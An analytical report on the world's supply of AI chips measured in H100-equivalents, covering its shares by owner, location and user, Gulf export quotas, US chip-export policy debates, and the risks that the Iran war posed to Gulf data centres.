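In January 2026, The Decoder reported a world total of over 15 million H100-equivalents. That figure was probably already a few months old, because companies had not yet published their sales for the last quarter of 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, uses a total of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026. Readers can find a more current figure in Epoch AI's sales database, which was updated on 24 November 2026.

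Most of the database's 90 percent ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. For the total of 20.2 million, that would be 13 to 30 million. The range for the total should be somewhat narrower, because errors for different chips partly cancel out and Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, the largest seller. It is least confident about Amazon.

These numbers are only approximate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, "roughly 25%" of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, almost the same as the total three months later, although the world was adding several million a quarter. Rounding probably explains most of the discrepancy.

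### Growth

The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

If the world's stock grows at the same rate as quarterly sales, a reader can project it forward:

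> Stock at the end of 2026 = 20.2 million × 2 = about 40 million H100-equivalents
>
> Stock at the end of 2025 = 40 million ÷ 2.5 = about 16 million
>
> Supply during 2026 = 40 million − 16 million = about 24 million

The production figures roughly agree. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents measured by total processing performance, or about 15 million measured by 8-bit performance if every chip is a GB300. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips (TPUs), shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter, twice as many as in the second. A full year at the average of those two quarters would add 6 million, bringing the total to 21 million before counting Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

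### Shares by owner

The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading hyperscalers, and Epoch AI finds that their share has fallen over time. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had probably moved to China by then would raise the Chinese share by three or four percentage points.

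All other owners hold the remaining 24 percent or so, which was about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Neoclouds are probably the most important of these owners. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres, according to Epoch AI. The others include research laboratories, private companies and national AI champions. G42's authorisation was equal to 2 percent of the 4 million.

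### Shares by location

A count by owner does not show where the chips are, because American companies own many data centres abroad. In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced a database of AI chip imports to fill this gap. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, so it includes chips that China makes for itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent in all other countries combined.

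In principle, the chips that stay in a country are those it makes plus those it imports, minus those it exports. If a Malaysian factory imports chips for 1,000 servers and sends 900 of the finished servers abroad, a count of imports alone would give Malaysia ten times too many. Getting the exports right is difficult for several reasons:

- **Customs codes are too broad and too narrow.** The data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* come from three codes that cover servers, GPUs and their parts. The same codes also include ordinary computers, and some AI goods come under other codes.
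- **Two countries may classify the same shipment differently.** In July 2025 the United States recorded more than twice as many imports from Taiwan under the main server code as Taiwan recorded in exports. Across all three codes the two sides agreed to within 3 percent, so most of the gap was a matter of labels. In March they had differed by about a fifth even across all three.
- **Some re-exports are missing from one side's records.** Malaysia recorded only a fraction of the server exports that China recorded as imports from it, so a database that relied on the Malaysian figures would leave those servers in Malaysia.
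- **A chip can wait in a warehouse after it crosses a border.** If 600,000 H200s really were in Hong Kong in November 2026, counting them as Chinese would add almost 2 percent of the world's stock to China's share, although no company on the mainland could use them.

An older method is to list known AI clusters and add up their computing power. In the list that Federal Reserve staff took from Epoch AI, the United States had 69 percent of the computing power in July 2025, China 18 percent, the European Union 4 percent and everyone else 10 percent. But the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and the Chinese figure is a lower bound because many Chinese sites are secret or poorly documented. CNAS's claim that the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for the most capable models comes from an Epoch AI study of clusters, published in June 2025. The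 imports database puts the two countries' combined share at about 82 percent, which leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world rather than 10. The database is the better source for a country's total supply because it also counts small sites, while the cluster list is more useful for judging who can train a very large model.

The Federal Reserve data also include planned clusters. In July 2025, the United States had 83 percent of the listed capacity outside China. If companies and governments built everything they had announced for 2030, its share would fall to 54 percent. That would require countries other than the United States, China and the EU's members to increase their listed capacity about 160-fold in five years. Because the 2030 figures depend on announced plans, they are not evidence that computing power is already moving out of the United States.

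### Shares by user

Many of the companies that use the most AI computing power own very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading American developers had at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
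| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the electrical power the company has disclosed, which roughly tripled each year to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wider because outsiders do not know how much of their computing power the parent companies reserve for these laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the models as involving some guesswork.

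The five medians total 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world's stock at the time. Cloud customers, advertising systems, social media feeds and smaller AI developers use most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. National buyers would then compete more directly with these laboratories for each year's chips.

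OpenAI will use chips at Stargate UAE that G42 probably owns. For a site like this, only counting chips by who uses them shows whether Emirati researchers have more computing power.

### The share of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI, as Nvidia loosely defines it, made up around 15 percent of the company's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that this category overlaps with neoclouds and other private owners. The sovereign share of all new computing power was smaller, perhaps nearer 10 percent, because Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design for their own data centres.

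In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion. If the sovereign share was still 15 percent, sovereign projects brought in about $16 billion in three months, around ten times the estimated price of G42's 35,000 chips. But the share may have changed since 2025, and some of the revenue came from networking.

The CNAS index measures projects and money instead of chips. Of its 185 projects, 59 percent involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 percent involve AI models, and 9 percent involve data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

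Investment is much more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. That would buy several thousand GB300s, enough for public services and for research on smaller models.

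CNAS cautions that these sums mix plans with spending. The two-thirds for the Emirates and Japan is therefore a share of disclosed plans and spending, and the two countries' share of installed chips could be very different. Totals can also be wrong if they count a whole partnership's value as one project's budget. For example, a computing project at the University of Cape Town has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million and belongs to a wider partnership worth $78.1 million. CNAS lists only the grant as the project's budget, but using the larger sum would overstate it about eighteenfold.

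Many of these projects also depend on the same suppliers, which a count of projects doesn't show. CNAS finds that American companies are involved in most of the infrastructure projects at nearly every level, from chips to cloud software. Of the 25 projects that adapt an existing model and name it, 14 use Llama, made by the American company Meta. CNAS considers it hard to imagine a government computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. In most sovereign projects, governments therefore have to compete with the hyperscalers for the same world supply of chips.

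### National supplies as shares of the total

A one-time authorisation or an existing data centre adds to a stock, so it should be compared with the world's stock at that date, while a yearly quota should be compared with a year's supply. Mixing the two produces large errors. For example, three years of the reported Emirati quota would come to 3.8 million H100-equivalents, which is 23 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But by the time the third year's chips had arrived, at the end of 2027, the world would have about 100 million at the present rate of growth, and the share would be less than 4 percent.

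The table assumes that every chip is a GB300 and that "GB300" means one GPU. It spreads Humain's plan evenly over three years and South Korea's over five. The last column assumes that 18 percent of each total is outside the United States and China.

| Supply | Stage | H100-equivalents | World total | Share of the world | Share outside the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Authorised | 177,000 together | Stock at the end of 2025: 16 million | 1.1% | 6% |
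| Emirati quota | Reported from a draft | 1.26 million a year | Supply in 2026: 24 million | 5% | 29% |
| G42's fifth of that quota | Reported from a draft | 253,000 a year | Supply in 2026: 24 million | 1% | 6% |
| Humain's plan with Nvidia | Announced | 1.5 million in all, 506,000 a year | Supply in 2026: 24 million | 2% | Up to 12% |
| South Korea's plan | Announced, small part installed | Up to 658,000 in all, 132,000 a year | Supply in 2026: 24 million | 0.5% | 3% |
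| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Installed | 1.2 million | Stock in early November 2026: 35 million | 3% | – |

All these shares are approximate. If the world totals are off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the Emirati quota is between 3.5 and 8 percent of the 2026 supply. Humain's share outside the United States and China is an upper limit because an unknown number of its chips are for American sites.

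Colossus 2 has almost seven times the computing power that the United States authorised for G42 and Humain together. South Korea's plan, which five recipients have until 2030 to complete, would provide just over half as much computing power as Colossus 2. Humain's full plan with Nvidia is about a quarter larger than Colossus 2, but it takes three years and includes American sites. One year of the Emirati quota would supply enough chips for another site the size of Colossus 2.

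If the Emirates received their full quota, they would get 5 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, but almost 30 percent of those going to countries other than the United States and China. Because factories are already close to full capacity, this would leave noticeably fewer chips for other buyers. The quota therefore matters more to smaller countries than its share of the world total suggests.

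The quota's effect would be much smaller if chips were counted by owner. American companies would own four-fifths of the chips in the quota, so only about 1 percent of the world's supply would go to an Emirati company.

The chips covered by the November 2025 authorisations and the Emirati quota would make little difference to the American lead over China. If 72 percent of the 2026 supply stays in the United States, the country adds about 48,000 H100-equivalents a day. The authorisations amount to less than four days of these additions, and a full year of the quota to less than four weeks. This weakens a common argument for the Gulf deals, made by the Middle East Institute (MEI), that the United States has to expand its computing capacity through partners abroad to "outscale China". The argument would be stronger if power shortages kept American companies from installing chips at home, because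 Gulf sites could then use chips that might otherwise stand idle.

### How a fixed quota shrinks

A quota that stays the same while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold a year loses 60 percent of its share every year. Had the Emirates received 500,000 GB300s in 2025, they would have had 13 percent of that year's supply. The same number in 2026 is 5 percent. The table continues the calculation, first with GB300s every year and then with chips that become 1.5 times faster each year, which is only an assumption:

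| Year | World supply | Quota of 500,000 GB300s | Quota of 500,000 new chips, each generation 1.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 million | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2027 | 61 million | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 2028 | 151 million | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The figures in the last column fall more slowly because part of the world's growth in computing power comes from faster chips, and a buyer whose quota is counted in chips benefits from these too. In one quarter, for example, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as fast. A quota counted in chips loses share only as fast as the number of chips grows, while a cap in total processing performance (TPP) loses share as fast as total computing power grows. The Diffusion Rule's cap for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, would have been roughly 0.05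 percent of the world's supply in those three years.

Growth may well slow before 2028, since each doubling needs more factories, memory and electricity. But even if supply grew by only 50 percent a year from 2026, 500,000 GB300s would make up 2.3 percent of supply in 2028.

A country's existing chips also become a smaller share of the world's stock as that stock grows. If G42 and Humain have installed all the chips the United States authorised in November 2025 and nothing more, their combined share falls from 1.1 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.4 percent a year later. The decline is steeper when measured by the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year.

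A buyer that wants to keep its share needs a quota that grows with the market. Under an existing US rule for China, the cap on each chip model rises with sales to American customers. An agreement could similarly set a country's quota as a percentage of the exporter's yearly production. The country would also need enough electricity to run the chips. To keep 5 percent of the world's supply in 2027, the Emirates would need 1.25 million GB300s that year, which would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, over half the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus.

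## Deciding whether to supply: arguments and replies

Selling AI chips to China carries different risks from selling them to the United Arab Emirates or to a small country with a few dozen GPUs. An argument that holds for one of these buyers may be wrong for the others, yet people often argue about chip exports as if all buyers were alike.

### Keeping buyers on American technology

The Trump administration's main argument for exporting is that countries that build their AI on American chips will keep buying them, which gives Washington influence. David Sacks, the administration's adviser on AI, applied this even to China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute wrote in January 2026 that chip exports would keep the Gulf "anchored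 to the American technology stack".

This works only if switching is expensive and the buyer doesn't already intend to switch. Switching is expensive, because engineers have to adapt their software and learn to run different machines, but China intends to do it anyway. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". The Emirates look more committed. Their ambassador to Washington said in May that the country was "all in on American tech" (Soliman 2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*). An ambassador has every reason to say this, so G42's removal of its Huawei equipment is better evidence.

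A country with American chips does not have to use American models, though. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) compares prices from early 2025. Nebius charged $2.40 to generate a million tokens (short pieces of text) with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. Anyone with enough Nvidia chips could also download R1 and run it. A supplier that wants influence over a country's AI therefore has to offer affordable models as well as chips.

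### Losing the market to China

Sacks also argued that strict controls had helped Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, gain market share. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls China a "viable alternative" for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. That seems right for models, cloud services and modest clusters, but Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for a Gulf campus. So Washington could lose a sale to Huawei if it refused Malaysia, while refusing G42 would, for now, mainly leave G42 with fewer chips.

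Opponents of sales to China itself draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, calls China's inability to make advanced chips at scale the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to ban all AI chip exports to China because he thinks a permissive policy on selling them could not be enforced. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS point out that Chinese buyers can move chips elsewhere once they are in China.

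Beijing's import limits have weakened both arguments. American sales cannot crowd out Huawei in the way Sacks hoped if Chinese officials block most of the chips. For the same reason, the approved H200s have not yet given Chinese developers the boost that McGuire fears.

Congress is now close to settling part of the dispute. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The January version of the act would also have exempted trusted American cloud companies from some licences when they installed chips in most other countries. Its sponsors evidently considered refusing China compatible with supplying partners faster.

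### Investment and allies

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States by early 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. The amount that reaches AI companies is much smaller. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites a reported total of $300 billion for Gulf investments in AI and puts the yearly flow in the tens of billions. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure may soon pass $1 trillion a year, so the Gulf's share is probably a few percent of that. Gulf money matters more to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which must raise money from outside investors, than to Google or Microsoft.

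The reply is that some of this money would have come anyway, because Gulf funds invest in American technology to make a profit. A fair count would include a project only if the investor can show that it depended on the chips.

Exports may also strengthen an alliance, but they can make the partner a target. CSIS reports that Gulf governments are asking whether their alignment with the United States caused the Iranian threat rather than protecting them from it. Responsible Statecraft argues that nobody fully explained the military side of American "compute diplomacy" to the host states.

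### Chips for domestic buyers and the GAIN AI Act

If chips are scarce, a chip sold abroad is one that an American company cannot buy. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, made this argument for the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have given American companies a right of first refusal. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) explains that chipmakers would have had to fill all outstanding American orders before exporting.

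The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20. The vote is weak evidence of support for the act itself, because the act was in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments to a much larger bill. Sacks had already urged Republican senators to drop the act. In November the White House's legislative office joined his effort, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Khawam reports that Congress left the act out of the final bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

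Both sides made claims about scarcity that can be checked. Baker Botts' *America First for AI Chips* summarises the supporters' view that every advanced chip sold abroad was lost to American research and growth. Opponents thought the shortage was exaggerated. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who told investors in October 2025 that the company had been "short the space or the power" rather than chips. That was good evidence at the time, but by August 2026 a memory shortage was limiting Nvidia's output, which has strengthened the supporters' case.

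Even so, the act would have done little about exports to the Gulf. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that the act covered a specified list of countries, most notably China, and Banks said it was aimed at countries under an arms embargo. Chipmakers could still have filled an Emirati order before an American one. A weaker version of the act's preference for American buyers survives in BIS's rules for sales to China, which require a certification about American orders.

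### Governments with poor human rights records

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as "not free". Their governments could use AI to watch or censor their citizens. Epoch AI cites a leaked 2025 memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed moral reservations about enriching "dictators" by taking Gulf investment, although he decided to seek it.

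One reply is that limiting the number of chips would barely hinder surveillance, because it needs so few of them. Suppose a country has 10 million people, each of whom writes 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) a day. In early 2025 Nebius charged $0.80 for R1 to read a million tokens:

> 10,000,000 × 1,000 tokens = 10 billion tokens a day
>
> 10,000 million tokens × $0.80 = $8,000 a day, or about $3 million a year

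Almost any supply of chips would give a government enough computing power for this. Only a near-total refusal to supply chips would make it difficult, and Chinese suppliers could easily provide the few chips needed.

Conditions on use are therefore more promising than a cap on quantity. Since 2020 BIS's policy has been to consider human rights when it reviews most licence applications, but it can do this only if there is an application. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have needed no licence since July 2026, so BIS has given up this check on the buyers most likely to abuse the technology.

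### Limits on dangerous AI

Governments may one day want to stop anyone from training AI systems above a certain level of capability. Such a limit would be easier to enforce if the largest clusters were in a few cooperative countries. Goujon and colleagues infer that this was one aim of the Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, an approved cloud company could install no more than 25 percent of its advanced computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one qualifying non-partner country. BIS has since abolished these limits.

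Exports add more to the problem if a dangerous system needs less computing power. G42's authorised chips have about 5 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so G42 could not match the leading laboratories. But those chips have far more computing power than the cluster on which SK Telecom trained its large model. As training becomes more efficient, smaller clusters will be able to do more.

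Supporters of exports can reply that Washington can attach inspections and location checks to American chips, but not to Huawei's. They can also argue that countries with no advanced AI may be less willing to accept limits written by the countries that have it. Both points are reasonable, but the first holds only if the supplier imposes the checks. At present, a large cluster abroad means that another government would have to agree to any limit.

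### Capacity abroad and the war with Iran

Computing power abroad is harder for the supplier to protect. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Chris Chivvis warned before the war that drones made Saudi Arabia and the Emirates dangerous homes for critical AI data centres, according to Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. Iran began striking Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, and the strikes soon reached data centres:

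- On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the Emirates. Debris damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.
- Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again on 23 March, according to The National (2026).
- In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, places the site near an air base that hosts American troops.
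- Cruise missiles later struck the data centre in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.
- On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, gives the details).

Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that one can fail without stopping the others. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. Most AWS customers recovered by restoring backups in other regions.

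Epoch AI describes the AWS sites as non-AI data centres, and there is no public evidence that the strikes destroyed a large AI cluster. MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* notes that only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres were affected in March. That proportion is a poor guide to the risk facing the largest one, because attackers choose their targets. Damage is also difficult to verify independently. DW cites evidence from the investigative group Bellingcat that the Emirati authorities repeatedly played down drone damage.

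Soliman argues that the Gulf can defend its data centres. By 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones, of which 253 got through, and 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 did. A 95 percent success rate against drones sounds high, but the risk to one site depends on how many drones Iran sends at it:

> Chance that at least one drone gets through = 1 − 0.95^(number of drones)

The chance that at least one drone gets through is 64 percent with 20 drones and 92 percent with 50. These figures assume that the defence stops each drone independently and that the site is no better protected than the average target. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold $3.6–4.6 billion of GB300s, so the owner would have good reason to pay for extra defences.

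Reuters' sources say the plan to disperse the Abu Dhabi campus would probably leave its first gigawatt in place with added protection. Officials are considering air defences, jamming equipment and underground buildings, and might put military data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading out the chips would limit the loss from any one strike but would give inspectors more sites to visit. Separating military from civilian computing would also help. RUSI explains that a data centre serving both can be a lawful target under certain conditions, and that an attacker usually cannot tell who is using it.

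The war has also made customers more cautious. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI, however, told Reuters it was making "good progress".

Soliman expects the Gulf's plans to survive because its money, energy and location have not changed. He may be right about money and location, but his point about energy is more doubtful. He says the Gulf has the cheapest energy in the world, while Epoch AI cites a researcher at the think tank GovAI who finds that energy costs more in the Emirates than in the United States.

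### What a buyer gains from chips at home

**Continuity.** Chips at home keep working if a cloud company withdraws or an undersea cable breaks. In a war, however, a country may need computing capacity abroad. AWS advised its customers to move out of the region, and RUSI notes that Ukraine expanded its digital public services while under Russian attack. A government that buys chips for continuity should therefore also keep a backup abroad, as Estonia does in its "data embassy".

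**Control over data** depends on who operates a data center as well as where it is. A government can apply its own law to a data center on its territory, but the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US courts order an American operator to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Encryption reduces this risk if only the buyer holds the keys.

**Bargaining power** requires scale. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. It estimates that Europe has about 5 percent. A country with a thousandth of the world's chips is too small to retaliate, but it can get a better price if it can refuse a bad offer and run an open model on its own chips instead.

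Even so, the buyer remains dependent. It needs licences or an exemption for new chips, spare parts for old ones, and software updates. A supplier government can also order its companies to withdraw support. Goujon and colleagues describe how the United States did this to China's chip factories in October 2022, when American toolmakers had to pull their service engineers out of advanced production lines. The factories kept running, partly because Japanese and Dutch companies continued to service their own machines. A buyer of Nvidia chips has no equivalent second source of support.

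Policy can also change faster than a data centre can be built. In April 2025 Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allowed them again a few months later. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Gulf governments' more immediate concern was whether Washington would become slower to approve exports.

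### Buying, renting or paying for models

Whether to buy or rent the chips depends mainly on how heavily they will be used. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, which works out to about $80,000 per GB300, including its share of the building and other equipment. Renting one at retail costs $5.00 an hour.

> Break-even time = $80,000 ÷ $5.00 = 16,000 hours

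If the chips are always busy, buying becomes cheaper than renting after 22 months. If they are busy half the time, it takes about three and a half years, and at 20 percent it takes nine, by which time the chips would be long out of date. Electricity adds only about 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but staff and repairs cost more. A customer who negotiates a rent of $3.00 an hour would need three years of constant use for buying to pay off. South Korea's idle GPUs suggest that governments should not assume constant use.

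A country that only wants to use AI may not need its own chips or rented ones:

| | What $1 million buys | Who can interrupt it | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning GB300s in a new data centre | About 12 GPUs for their working life | The supplier can withhold parts and new chips, but the old ones keep running | Constant or secret work |
| Renting GB300s | About 23 GPUs for a year | The cloud company or its government, within days | One training run, or uncertain demand |
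| Paying for a model by use | 17 billion tokens from o1 or 417 billion from R1, at early 2025 prices | The company that runs the model, within minutes | Chatbots and office work |

A government could own enough chips to run tax, health and emergency services on an open model, rent more when it wants to train a model, and pay for the best commercial models for everything else. Owning enough for the essential services costs far less than a national champion, and it protects the services where a cut-off would do the most harm.

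### Countries with almost no chips

US licensing is often not the main obstacle for countries with almost no chips. Most African countries are outside the Country Groups that trigger a licence requirement, and mainly lack money, electricity and a place in the queue for chips. The University of Cape Town's $4.2 million grant would buy one rack of 72 GB300s, with little left for anything else.

Large deals between Washington and the Gulf leave fewer chips for other countries, which therefore have reason to dislike them. Some of these countries want computing power of their own. In 2025, Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of Cassava Technologies, announced a plan to install about 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five African countries and argued that African businesses should not have to look beyond the continent for computing power.

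Soliman sees the Gulf as a hub that could serve small countries. A message takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the eastern United States. That difference matters for a voice assistant but hardly for generating a long report. But the hub's customers would depend on the US and UAE governments, and on a site that Iran has threatened. Before relying on a hub, a small country should ask for a reserved share of its capacity at a fixed price. It could also buy a cluster jointly with its neighbours, since a shared cluster is easier to keep busy.

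### Facts and values

| Dispute | A measurement that would help | The judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Do exports delay American buyers? | Waiting times for American orders, and the number of chips in storage without power | How much delay at home an ally is worth |
| Would a refused buyer turn to China? | Orders that refused buyers then placed with Huawei | Whether a small Chinese cluster matters |
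| Do exports bring investment? | Projects that began only because of a chip deal | Whether to accept money from authoritarian governments |
| Do exports help repression? | Audits of how government agencies use the chips | How much harm to citizens outweighs a strategic gain |
| Do exports make limits on AI harder? | The number of large clusters abroad, and the share open to inspection | Whether a few governments or many should control powerful AI |
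| Is a Gulf site safe enough? | Interception rates at defended sites | How much risk the host's population should bear |

The disputes about delay and investment could narrow quickly if chipmakers and governments published the relevant figures, but this would not settle the disputes about repression or control of powerful AI, because people who agree on the figures could still disagree about what to do.

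### Questions to answer before signing

The supplier should ask:

1. What would this buyer do if we refused, and how many chips could it get elsewhere?
2. Which American customers would wait longer, and for how long?
3. Which promised investments would not happen without the chips?
4. Which government agencies will use the computing power, and who will check what they do with it?
5. Could the site train a model that we might later want to restrict, and would the host agree to stop it?
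6. Who will defend the site, and are we prepared to help if someone attacks it?
7. If an attack destroys the chips, will replacements count towards the agreed maximum?

The buyer should ask:

1. What do we need to do that we cannot do by renting chips or paying for a model?
2. How busy will the chips be in their third year?
3. Which services must keep running if the supplier cuts us off, and how many chips do they need?
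4. How long could we run on the spare parts and software we already have?
5. Who can read our data, and under whose law?
6. Where is our backup if someone destroys the data centre?
7. What happens to our payments if the supplier's government refuses the next licence?
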